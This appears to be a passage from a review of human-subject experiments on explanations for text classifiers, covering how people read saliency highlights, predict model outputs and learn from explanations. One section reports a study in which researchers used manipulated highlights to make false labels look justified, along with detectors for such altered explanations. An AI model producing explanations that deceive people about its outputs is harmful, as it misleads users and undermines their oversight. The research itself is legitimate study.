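With 7,706 participants in the second comparison, the effect of 0.09 is statistically significant but tiny. Among the beer-review participants, whose scores had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, it would be about half a point. Haag found an effect of 0.11 for highlights and similar explanations that score the parts of an input, and this was not significantly different from the effects of examples and counterfactuals.

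Experiments with a low risk of bias, judged by features such as how researchers assigned people to groups, found an effect of 0.05, which was not significant, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The comparison group also mixes people who saw only the AI's answer with people who saw a confidence score as well. If the score helps, as it probably did with the beer reviews, 0.09 overstates what an explanation adds to a display that already includes a score.

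## How people misread highlighted words

Highlights did little to help people spot wrong labels on beer reviews, toxic comments or contracts. To catch a mistake from a highlight, a reader has to see how strongly the word is marked, work out why the word would matter, and decide whether that makes the label more or less believable. People can make mistakes at any of these steps, and experiments have studied each one.

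### How important a highlighted word looks

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews. Red shading supposedly showed how much each word had influenced a sentiment classifier, with deeper red meaning more influence. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the classifier, on a scale from 1 to 7.

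There was in fact no classifier; the researchers chose the shade of every word at random, separately for each participant. If long words got higher ratings than short ones, the difference had to come from the readers, because the shading had nothing to do with length. Nobody had to decide what the "correct" rating for a given shade was, either.

The researchers fitted a statistical model with a separate curve for each possible influence and an adjustment for some people rating everything higher than others do. Colour had by far the largest effect, but several other influences were significant. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones. Words got lower ratings in long sentences and when other words in the sentence were darker. Ratings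 also rose gradually over the session.

The researchers ran two more experiments. In one, 25 German speakers rated words in a supposed fact-checking task, again with random shading. In the other, 60 crowdworkers saw real scores for a sentiment classifier, calculated with a gradient-based method.

| Significant influence on ratings | English, random | German, random | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
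| Colour | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Place in the session | yes | yes | no |
| Colour rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |

Only word length distorted the ratings in all three experiments. The size of these effects is hard to picture because the model measures them on an underlying scale, not in points out of seven. The test statistics give a rough idea, though they measure the strength of the evidence more than the size of the effect. In the first experiment, the statistic was 729 for colour, 4.2 for word length and 1.6 for positive or negative meaning. The fitted curves also show a much larger effect for colour. People mostly go by the shading, so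 the distortions probably matter most when two words have similar shades.

Participants' comments suggest that some made a different mistake, rating text by how important they themselves would have found it. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they were "uncertain why the period at the end of the sentence would be important". A highlight like this should alert a reader to a bad classifier, but the participant discounted it because it made no sense.

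### Neighbouring words

The shade of "New" might affect how important "York" looks, because people don't read words one at a time. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using Wikipedia sentences and the same 1-to-7 question. Their first experiment shaded words at random, and the analysis included 64 people.

When a word and the one to its left belonged to the same phrase, people rated the word as more important if the left one was dark and less important if it was pale. A moderately shaded "York", for example, looked more important after a dark "New" than after a pale one. Unrelated neighbours on either side had the opposite effect, so a dark neighbour made a word look less important.

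The evidence for these effects of neighbouring words is much weaker than for word length. Their test statistics were between 0.5 and 1.5, compared with 16 for word length and 581 for colour, and two of the three significant results only just passed the usual threshold. The pattern also changed in a second experiment, in which 36 people saw SHAP scores for a real model, BART. Only a right-hand neighbour from the same phrase had a significant effect there. It moved ratings of faint words towards its own shade and ratings of medium words away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the pattern changed because real scores of adjacent words depend on each other, unlike random ones. It seems safe to say that neighbours can change how a highlight looks, but not in which direction.

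### Two attempts at a better display

In the experiment with real scores, Schuff and colleagues also tried two alternatives to ordinary shading. In the first, a program used the results of the earlier English experiment to lighten words that people were likely to overrate and darken words they were likely to underrate. The second replaced the shading with a bar chart, which gives every word the same space regardless of its length.

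The bar chart eliminated the effect of word length. The colour correction eliminated the upward drift over the session, but it replaced the original word-length effect with a different one that was just as strong. Most of the other distortions remained with both displays. People still judged each word relative to the others when they saw bars, although the researchers had expected a bar's visible minimum and maximum to prevent this.

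All these experiments measured perceived importance, and none asked people to accept or reject a label. Someone who slightly overrates long words may judge labels just as well as someone who doesn't.

### Words that seem to count the wrong way

Even a reader who sees the shading accurately may not understand why a word matters. "Problems" can count in favour of a product, and "fit" can count against one. Customers expect a car part to fit, so they tend to mention it only when it doesn't. "Minutes" is a good sign in reviews of car products, where it describes a quick installation, and a bad sign in reviews of pet products, where it describes how soon the product broke.

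Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, developed a way to automatically detect words that are likely to puzzle people. They trained a logistic regression on 200,000 Amazon reviews in each of five product categories and took the 200 words with the largest positive weights and the 200 with the largest negative weights. They then used BART, as a stand-in for an ordinary reader, to estimate the probability that each word was positive in such reviews. A word is likely to puzzle people if the classifier treats it as positive but BART's estimate is below 20%, or if the classifier treats it as negative but the estimate is above 80%. Words with estimates between 20% and 80% are unclear whichever way the classifier treats them.

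To check how well BART stood in for human judgements, the researchers had five crowdworkers judge each of 600 words as positive, negative or "not sure". BART's probabilities had a correlation of 0.91 with the average judgements.

The same 300 crowdworkers then each judged four puzzling words. The classifier really did need these words, since removing any one of them made it significantly worse. One group of 50 had no help, and five other groups of 50 had one or two of the following:

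- A pie chart with the shares of positive and negative training reviews among those containing the word.
- A sample of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing it.
- Short phrases typical of each label, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes". To find them, a program started from the word and added its neighbours until BART was more than 80% sure of the sentiment. It then picked phrases that were common but different in meaning.

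Participants said which label the word was a sign of and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. They also listed situations in which a reviewer might use it that way. Without help, they chose the right label 50% of the time, and only 25% of the time did they both choose it and accept the word as strong evidence. Guessing would give the same results. The table shows which kinds of help led to a significant improvement:

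| Help | Right label | Right label and accepted as evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Phrases | yes | no | yes |
| Pie chart and reviews | yes | yes | no |
| Pie chart and phrases | yes | yes | yes |

Only the pie chart and phrases together improved all three measures. The pie chart nearly reveals the right label, so its success in the first column is unsurprising. People who saw only the pie chart accepted the classifier's use of the word more often, but they were no better at explaining why a reviewer would use it that way. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone can persuade people that a classifier is right without helping them understand it. People with two kinds of help found the system more understandable, helpful and trustworthy than people without help did, but people with only the pie chart did not.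 None of the groups became more confident in their answers.

Participants saw the words by themselves, not highlighted in a review with a label to accept or reject. Knowing why "problems" is a good sign should stop a reader from rejecting a correct label because of that word, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Stated trust and changed answers

When highlights are puzzling, trusting a classifier less and following it less don't always go together, as Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) found in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*. Their participants marked 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then with a classifier's labels. The second set was identical to the first, although the instructions called it "very similar". After exclusions, 286 people remained, in nine groups.

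Each group saw one of three classifiers. The best was a neural network with 97% accuracy. The second was a logistic regression that the researchers weakened to 76% accuracy by setting every positive weight to 1 and every negative weight to −1. The third was the neural network trained on reversed labels, so it was right only 3% of the time. Each classifier came with four faithful highlights per tweet, four random ones, or none. When the researchers kept only the highlighted words, the label stayed the same at least 97% of the time with faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with random ones.

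In the table, stated trust is the average score on a 19-item questionnaire. The last column shows how often people switched to the classifier's answer when their own was right and the classifier's was wrong.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Stated trust | Right answer given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 36% |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
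| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy had the largest effect on how much people said they trusted it. Highlights never increased that trust, and random highlights significantly lowered it when the classifier was 76% accurate. With the best classifier, people who saw no highlights reported the most trust but were the least likely to make a mistake by following it. People reported the same trust with faithful and random highlights, but they gave up right answers about twice as often with the faithful ones.

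Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people fill in a questionnaire attentively but react to highlights with less thought. The result may also be due to chance. The best classifier made only one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, so with about 32 people per group, the 36% represents at most a dozen people. The researchers describe this measure as ambiguous and highly variable, and the differences disappear with the 76% classifier.

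Participants also rated the 3% accurate classifier as much less predictable than the 97% accurate one, although the two were equally predictable because they always gave opposite labels. Anyone who noticed this could have reversed the less accurate classifier's labels and been right 97% of the time.

### Highlights in support of a false label

Some highlighting methods can pick out words that support any label, including one that the classifier didn't choose. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) used Grad-CAM in this way to deceive people about film reviews. For some reviews, participants saw the label that a neural network with 87% accuracy had chosen, along with the matching highlights. For others, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the false one. Such words are easy to find, since even a favourable review may complain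 that one actor was "grossly miscast".

The researchers recruited 200 crowdworkers and kept 140, after dropping those who spent under five seconds per question or gave the same answer every time. Each person saw 25 reviews and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the label was correct. The average was 3.74 for real labels and 3.58 for reversed ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

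The true gap between right and wrong labels may be slightly larger, because reversing a wrong label makes it right. If the reviews were a random sample, correcting for this raises the gap from 0.16 to about 0.22 points, which is still small for a task that most people can do by reading the review. No group saw reversed labels without highlights, so it isn't clear how much the highlights contributed to the small gap, and many participants may simply have skimmed the reviews.

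Detection software did better when the researchers trained it on examples of honest and altered explanations. It was over 90% accurate for large alterations, but often close to guessing for small ones. Schneider and colleagues also prove that some deceptions cannot be detected without knowledge of the subject. For example, if a program swaps the labels "cat" and "dog" and gives matching explanations, only someone who knows what cats and dogs are can tell that the labels are wrong.

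### Three routes to rejecting a label

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while using a model's predictions. Most weren't laypeople, as 73% used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts. Half the participants estimated incomes from personal data, and the other half guessed which of five professions people had from their online biographies. Both tasks used a random forest model.

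Participants judged 16 cases alone and then the same cases with predictions, six of which were wrong. Eight cases came with LIME explanations, which for biographies were highlighted words. The other eight came with the two most similar training examples, together with the model's prediction and the right answer for each. The researchers identified three routes by which people overruled the model:

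1. **Knowledge of the task.** A person with a firm opinion can ignore the prediction. One participant knew that some truck drivers earn good money and dismissed the model's income estimate for one.
2. **Judgement of the highlighted words.** One participant noticed that the model had picked up "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person wasn't a professor.
3. **Beliefs about where the model fails.** Participants became suspicious when the model had been wrong about both similar examples, or when the evidence for and against its prediction was evenly balanced.

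The published counts show how often the 13 people who judged biographies were right before and after they saw the prediction:

| Prediction | Explanation | Right alone | Right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Highlights | 17 of 39 | 9 of 39 |
| Wrong | Similar biographies | 20 of 39 | 19 of 39 |
| Right | Highlights | 47 of 65 | 58 of 65 |
| Right | Similar biographies | 41 of 65 | 55 of 65 |

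After seeing the model's predictions with highlighted words, people gave up nearly half of their right answers on the cases the model got wrong. Nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so the prediction itself may have caused some of this loss. Participants' remarks suggest that the highlights contributed. One complained that the highlights made people "think less", and another described scanning the coloured words instead of reading. In four of the ten cases where someone gave up a right answer, they disagreed with the highlighted words but still followed the prediction.

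The similar biographies made the third route easy. The model was wrong about both similar biographies in 10 of the 39 cases with a wrong prediction and in none of the 65 with a right one. Participants gave the right answer in nine of those ten cases. The highlights also contained a clue, because the weights for and against the prediction were close to balanced in 21 of the 39 cases with a wrong prediction and in only 10 of the 65 with a right one. But participants rarely noticed this, and they were right in 5 of the 21. A confidence score would probably have shown the same uncertainty in a single number.

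The advantage of similar examples over highlights may not hold for other tasks. In the 2024 study of contract claims, training examples were no better than highlights, and Haag's 2026 meta-analysis found no significant difference between the two. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment that found no benefit from examples showed only ones the model got right, which gave people no warning of its mistakes.

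### What a highlight can reveal without this knowledge

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formally distinguishes the true rule that connects texts with labels from the rule that the model follows. The model makes an error wherever the two rules give different labels. Most explanations come from the model's rule alone, so they can teach a reader how the model behaves, but the reader needs some knowledge of the true rule to recognise an error. In the paper's experiments, people agreed with predictions more often when the design kept them from using their intuitions.

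A reader who doesn't know the task can learn from highlights that "Chicago" pushes hotel reviews towards "deceptive". They may then be able to guess the classifier's next label, but they have no grounds for calling that label wrong. They can still catch some false explanations. For example, if two texts differ in a single word and get different labels, that word must have affected the label, so an explanation that gives it no weight is false.

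Someone who can judge the text but not the highlighted words can still reject a wrong label, such as a negative label on a favourable review. But a puzzling highlighted word, such as "problems", may make a correct label look wrong. Typical phrases from the training reviews can help explain why the word was highlighted, though a reader may take a plausible explanation as proof that the label is right.

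A reader who doesn't know where the model fails has to check every text with equal care. Similar examples with known answers can help, even for people who know little about the task. In the 2023 think-aloud experiment, the five participants who had done worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% when they saw such examples. Some of that gain is probably luck, since people selected for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway.

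## Predicting what the classifier will do

To test whether explanations help people learn how a classifier behaves, researchers ask them to predict its output. With that knowledge, a moderator can tell in advance which posts to double-check, and a developer can tell what to fix.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran a forward simulation test in four phases:

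1. People study 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, but no explanations.
2. They put the examples away and predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the output for the same new cases again.

The measured effect of the explanations is the change in how accurately people predicted the model's output from phase 2 to phase 4. The model was wrong on half of the new cases, so someone who judged every case correctly but knew nothing about the model would score only 50%.

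In counterfactual simulation, people see a text, its true label and the model's prediction, and then predict the model's output for an edited version of the text. In a second round, they also see an explanation of the original prediction. People have less to remember in this task, because the explanation stays on the screen and is about a very similar text. The edits had an even chance of changing the model's output.

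Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations. But no participant did both rounds without explanations, and seeing the same material a second time might improve predictions by itself.

### Hiding the explanations at test time

If people can see the explanation of the prediction they are trying to guess, it may reveal the answer. LIME's output includes the predicted probability, and even without it, a reader could guess the label from the colours. People could then predict well without learning how the classifier works, much as they could by using the highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Forward tests therefore hide the explanations while people predict, and counterfactual tests explain only the original text.

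Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, kept the explanations on screen while people predicted the classifier's output. Their classifier groups words into concepts, adds up the evidence for each, and highlights the matching passages. People predicted correctly for 80.8% of beer reviews without explanations and 98.3% with them. For news articles, the figure rose from 70.8% to 86.7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved people's understanding of the model. However, the highlights may simply have revealed the labels, and the experiment did not check for this by testing people later without them.

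### Film reviews and incomes

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics and so knew more than most laypeople. Some predicted whether a neural network would label a one-sentence film review positive or negative. Others predicted whether a second network, given a person's record, would estimate that the person earned over $50,000 a year.

The experiment compared LIME and Anchors rules with two other methods. The prototype method uses a network that classifies by similarity to stored examples, and shows the closest one. The decision-boundary method shows a short series of edits that ends in a different label. A final group saw a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points:

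| Explanation | Film reviews, both tests | Incomes, both tests | Forward test, both datasets | Counterfactual test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Accuracy before) | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

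Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, the one for LIME on incomes and the one for prototypes in the counterfactual test. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one to pass the usual threshold by chance. No method clearly helped with film reviews, but the margins of error there were 9 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Some participants also said they struggled in the forward test to remember what they had learned.

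One of the edited reviews shows when an explanation can help. The network labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and LIME gave "funny" and "moment" the main positive weights. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept both of those words, so the label was likely to stay the same, and it did. Among people who saw LIME or prototype explanations, correct predictions rose from three out of six to five out of six.

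In the other review, the edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes, and the label changed from positive to negative. Under the Anchors rule, "bittersweet" was enough for a positive label, but the rule didn't cover reviews without that word. To predict the effect of an edit, people need to know which words are necessary for the label. After seeing explanations, people got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this review.

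Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating, 4.8 out of 7, but improved participants' accuracy by only one point. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, the chance of a correct prediction differed by between −2.9 and +5.2 points when an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4, so the ratings were at best a weak guide to whether participants would predict correctly.

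### Detectors of machine-generated text

Most people know which words make a film review positive, but they have much less idea of what distinguishes ChatGPT's writing from a person's. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, ran a four-phase forward test with three classifiers that make this distinction. The participants were 36 students with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each saw one classifier and one type of explanation. The researchers paired each explained document with a test document whose explanation was similar, so that participants could more easily apply what they had learned.

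| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change | "Will help me predict", out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | −13.12% | 3.31 |
| Anchors | 69.4% | 69.9% | +0.67% | 2.51 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | +3.07% | 2.84 |

The 13.12% fall in accuracy after LIME explanations is relative to the starting accuracy and equals 9.7 percentage points. The published figures imply that 12 people made 216 predictions in each round, getting 160 right before the explanations and 139 right after. Schoenegger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006, but their test treats all 216 predictions as independent even though each person made 18 of them. The evidence is therefore probably weaker than the p-value suggests, though accuracy did fall for all three detectors. The changes with SHAP and Anchors were not statistically significant.

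People also rated LIME highest on all three questions: whether the explanation showed why the detector had chosen its label, whether it showed how the detector worked, and whether it would help with the next predictions. They answered before the second round, and they turned out to be wrong about how much LIME would help them.

One possible reason is that LIME highlights only ten words, which is easy to read but leaves a lot out, while SHAP scores every word. LIME's highlights also seem to have been less faithful to the detectors. The researchers mixed human and ChatGPT sentences in one document and checked whether the top-scoring word came from a sentence of the type the detector had reported. It did 69.2% of the time with SHAP and 54.6% with LIME, compared with 56.5% for random scores. Students who studied LIME's highlights carefully may have learned patterns that the detectors didn't follow.

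Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of faithfulness directly in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI sorted by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Shading marked the stretch but didn't reveal the answer, so the researchers could leave it on screen during the test. With the shading in the right place, people correctly predicted 69.0% of the AI's outputs. When only 70% of the shading overlapped the right place, accuracy was 54.4%, close to chance, but 40% of those people still said they understood how the AI worked. Even with perfect shading, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% right, and many of the others stayed near chance.

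Written explanations can also make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered versions of a question. When they saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Explanations helped when they contained a rule that also covered the altered question. But some people gave up a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation. One participant did so after reading GPT-4's comparison of mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferring that it would call police work dangerous.

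Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people to make these predictions, because it is faster. Hong and Roth's results suggest that language models are a poor substitute. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker language model, about 15 for a stronger one, and two for people. On the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, when random guesses would match half the time. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which used five language models as predictors, explanations from two models gave no benefit. Training those two models to explain their behavior helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

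### Editing a review to lower the classifier's confidence

To predict the classifier's label, a person has to weigh everything in the text. Someone who has learned that "my" is evidence for "deceptive" may have no idea how the classifier will label a long review, but can replace "my" with "the" and expect its confidence in "deceptive" to fall. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, used such edits to detect partial knowledge that a prediction test would miss.

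In one study, 173 crowdworkers guessed how a classifier would label hotel reviews. They then had three minutes to edit each review to lower the classifier's confidence in its label, without changing what the review said about the stay. During 20 practice reviews, they saw the label, confidence score and highlights change as they typed. They also did ten test reviews, one after every two practice reviews, which worked the same way but without explanations. This order made it easier to remember what they had learned from the practice reviews.

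The two classifiers were a linear model with 87.8% accuracy and BERT with 89.8%. Some people saw explanations of BERT's predictions from LIME or from integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the actual text. For two other groups, the researchers trained a second linear model to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 additional reviews. It matched BERT on 88.2% of them, and the researchers used its weights to produce the highlights. One of these groups also saw a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each label. Unlike the highlights, this list is a global explanation because it describes the classifier's behavior over all reviews.

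| Classifier | Explanation during practice | Labels guessed | Average fall in confidence at test, in points | Labels changed at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
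| BERT | Same, with word lists | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, which were only slightly better than chance. This is a stronger negative result than Hase and Bansal's, because these participants could test their ideas by editing the reviews. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so they saw the classifier's output for about 225 different texts.

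The linear model's weights helped people lower the model's confidence by three more points at test. The article's text reports this gain as significant, but its table gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 6.0, so the evidence is borderline. During practice, with the weights on the screen, people changed 36.7% of the labels, compared with 8.2% without explanations, but this advantage almost disappeared at test.

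Neither LIME nor integrated gradients made people better at editing the reviews BERT classified at test. People did pay attention to the highlights. With LIME, 67% of the first words they replaced were among the top fifth of highlighted words. But during practice, edits to words highlighted by LIME contributed less to the fall in BERT's confidence than edits to words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitation model.

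The imitation model's weights alone led to a gain that was not significant at the usual threshold. Adding the word lists had a clear effect, with confidence falling by 14.3 points more than without explanations. The lists weren't available during the test, but people evidently remembered some of the words, since 18% of their insertions contained one. A list shows directly which words matter in general, whereas people who see only highlights have to work this out from 20 reviews. No group saw a list based on LIME's scores, so the format of the explanation may have mattered more than the imitation model behind it.

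### Whether prediction and ratings carry over to decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the same two kinds of explanation in a prediction task and a decision task. The experiments used photographs of food, not text, and a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage and was right 75% of the time. One explanation showed four photographs of similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 other people judged the meals themselves, and most of them saw the AI's answer and an explanation.

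| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer predicted correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Average trust in the prediction task, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Right decision when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decision when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Average trust in the decision task, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

The two explanations seemed equally good in the prediction task, but when people made decisions with the AI's help, they caught more of its mistakes with the photographs. Ratings were no better a guide. People who made decisions trusted the AI more with ingredient lists, and 63% preferred them, while 62% of people in the prediction task preferred the photographs. Each person saw only three wrong answers with each explanation and caught, on average, about half a mistake more with the photographs, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got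 the same main results.

People could see the explanations while they predicted, so the first experiment measured how well they could read an explanation, not what they had learned from earlier ones. A test with hidden explanations might match decisions better.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because of mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can make a decision after barely glancing at it. Participants in the prediction task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people making decisions may have skipped the work and accepted the AI's answer. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, and eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction task. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely.

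Predicting a classifier's answer and deciding whether to accept it can also have different right answers. A person who expects the classifier to make a particular mistake, and is right, would still be wrong to accept that answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats helping people judge whether an answer is correct as a separate property of an explanation.

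## What people learn from explanations

People who use a classifier's explanations may become better at doing the task on their own, recognising when the classifier is likely to be wrong, or understanding how text classifiers work in general. They may gain one of these abilities without the others. For example, a student may learn that a classifier adds up the weights of words without getting any better at spotting fake hotel reviews, and someone who becomes good at spotting them may not know which ones the classifier gets wrong.

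### Tutorials on fake hotel reviews

When people label texts by reading them, as they often do for sentiment, a classifier learns to imitate something people can already do. For fake hotel reviews, the labels come from knowing who wrote each review. Most people can't tell fake reviews from genuine ones, and a classifier can find patterns that nobody has noticed. Lai and colleagues argued in 2020 that explanations of such a classifier could be used to teach people, and they built short tutorials from a linear support vector machine that was 86.3% accurate.

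One tutorial listed six guidelines from earlier research, for example that deceptive reviews use more verbs and say more about things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. Three others each used ten reviews from the training data, chosen at random, by submodular pick, or by a new algorithm based on spaced repetition. The new algorithm counts a word as covered only if it appears in two reviews at least three places apart. Participants judged each review, then saw the right answer, the classifier's label and its ten most important words, with red for "deceptive" and green for "genuine". The fifth tutorial combined the guidelines with the spaced-repetition reviews.

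Eighty crowdworkers took each of the five tutorials, and another 80 had no training. All of them then judged 20 new reviews without help. The trained groups were right about 60% of the time, or on about 12 of the 20 reviews, compared with 10 for guessing. All five did better than the untrained group, but the difference was statistically significant only for the guidelines and the randomly chosen reviews. Selecting examples carefully had no detectable benefit.

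About 90% of participants who had the combined tutorial found it useful, a significantly higher share than among those who had random examples. But only the random examples led to a significant gain over no training.

In a second experiment, everyone had the combined tutorial and most people also had help while judging the reviews. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the classifier's label, the guidelines and a statement of its accuracy did not raise it significantly further. Of the 320 people who had red and green highlights, 26 beat the classifier on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with 2 of the 480 people in the first experiment. Luck could account for most of this result, which Lai and colleagues see as a hopeful sign. Someone who is right 70% of the time, independently of a classifier that is right 86.3% of the time, would beat it on about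 7% of sets of 20 reviews.

In a third experiment, everyone saw highlights, but only some people had a tutorial. The tutorials improved people's accuracy with every kind of highlight, so they also helped people use the highlights. The source of the highlights mattered more than the tutorials. People did best with highlights based on the support vector machine's word weights, although BERT classified more accurately, at 90.9%. LIME's highlights for BERT came second, and highlights based on BERT's attention, an internal measure of how much the network draws on each word, came last. Attention has no positive or negative sign, so those highlights couldn't show which label a word supported.

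### Why "Chicago" is hard to learn from

Before these experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering graduate students think aloud as they worked through a tutorial and then 20 reviews. All eight who had seen the guidelines remembered and applied a couple of them. Of the 12 who had seen example reviews, seven relied on memorising words. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive."

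All 12 participants were confused about why the classifier treated particular words as signs of one label or the other, and they made up reasons to help them remember. Some reasons were good, such as one student's observation that a review "didn't have anything specific to offer", which is close to one of the guidelines. Another student decided that nobody would take the time to write more than five lines, a rule that came from neither the guidelines nor the highlights.

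It helps to know why "Chicago" is a sign of a deceptive review. A person who knows that invented reviews tend to name the city instead of particular places can apply the idea to words the tutorial never highlighted and work out where the classifier's rule would fail. In a review of a New York hotel, "Chicago" is more likely to be a specific comparison with another trip, so it should no longer count as a sign of deception. Someone who has only memorised the word would still treat it as one. The experiments couldn't measure this advantage because all the reviews were of the same 20 Chicago hotels.

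Lai and colleagues suggest that future tutorials should explain why a word is informative, or ask people to propose a theory and test it by editing the review. Arora and colleagues later gave people the second kind of practice in an experiment, but measured how well they could change the classifier's confidence rather than how well they could recognise fake reviews.

### Explanations without an answer

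The tutorials made people study the explanations, but in ordinary use people have a decision to make and can take the model's answer without reading the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn anything under those conditions. The study used a nutrition task rather than a text task. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient (carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre). The AI was simulated and always gave the right answer.

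Each participant answered three questions on each of eight facts, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. The first question measured what they already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned. The researchers divided each person's improvement by the largest improvement possible. Someone who went from getting a third of their answers right to two thirds would score 0.5, because they had made half the possible improvement. If a person got worse, the researchers divided the fall by the starting score instead.

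The three experiments differed in how the AI helped. In one, people saw its answer and a short explanation before choosing. In another, they chose first, then saw both and could change their minds. In the last, they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer from it. Every participant also answered some questions without the AI and then saw "Correct" or "Not quite", with or without an explanation.

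| | Answer and explanation | Own choice first, then both | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 251 | 268 | 221 |
| Improvement while the AI helped | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Learning from the AI's help | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Learning from "Correct" or "Not quite" | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Learning from that message with an explanation | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices at the time. Only the explanation without an answer led to more learning than the bare message, and a repeat of that experiment with new participants had the same result. Making people choose first didn't help them learn, even though they had already thought about the question. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who see an answer just accept or reject it, while people who see only an explanation have to use it.

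No experiment directly compared the explanation alone with the explanation plus the answer, so the scores of 0.34 and 0.21 come from different groups of people. The display also differed, since green arrows pointed to the explanation in one case and to the answer in the others. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, scoring 0.39 when they saw only the explanation, while the rest scored 0.26.

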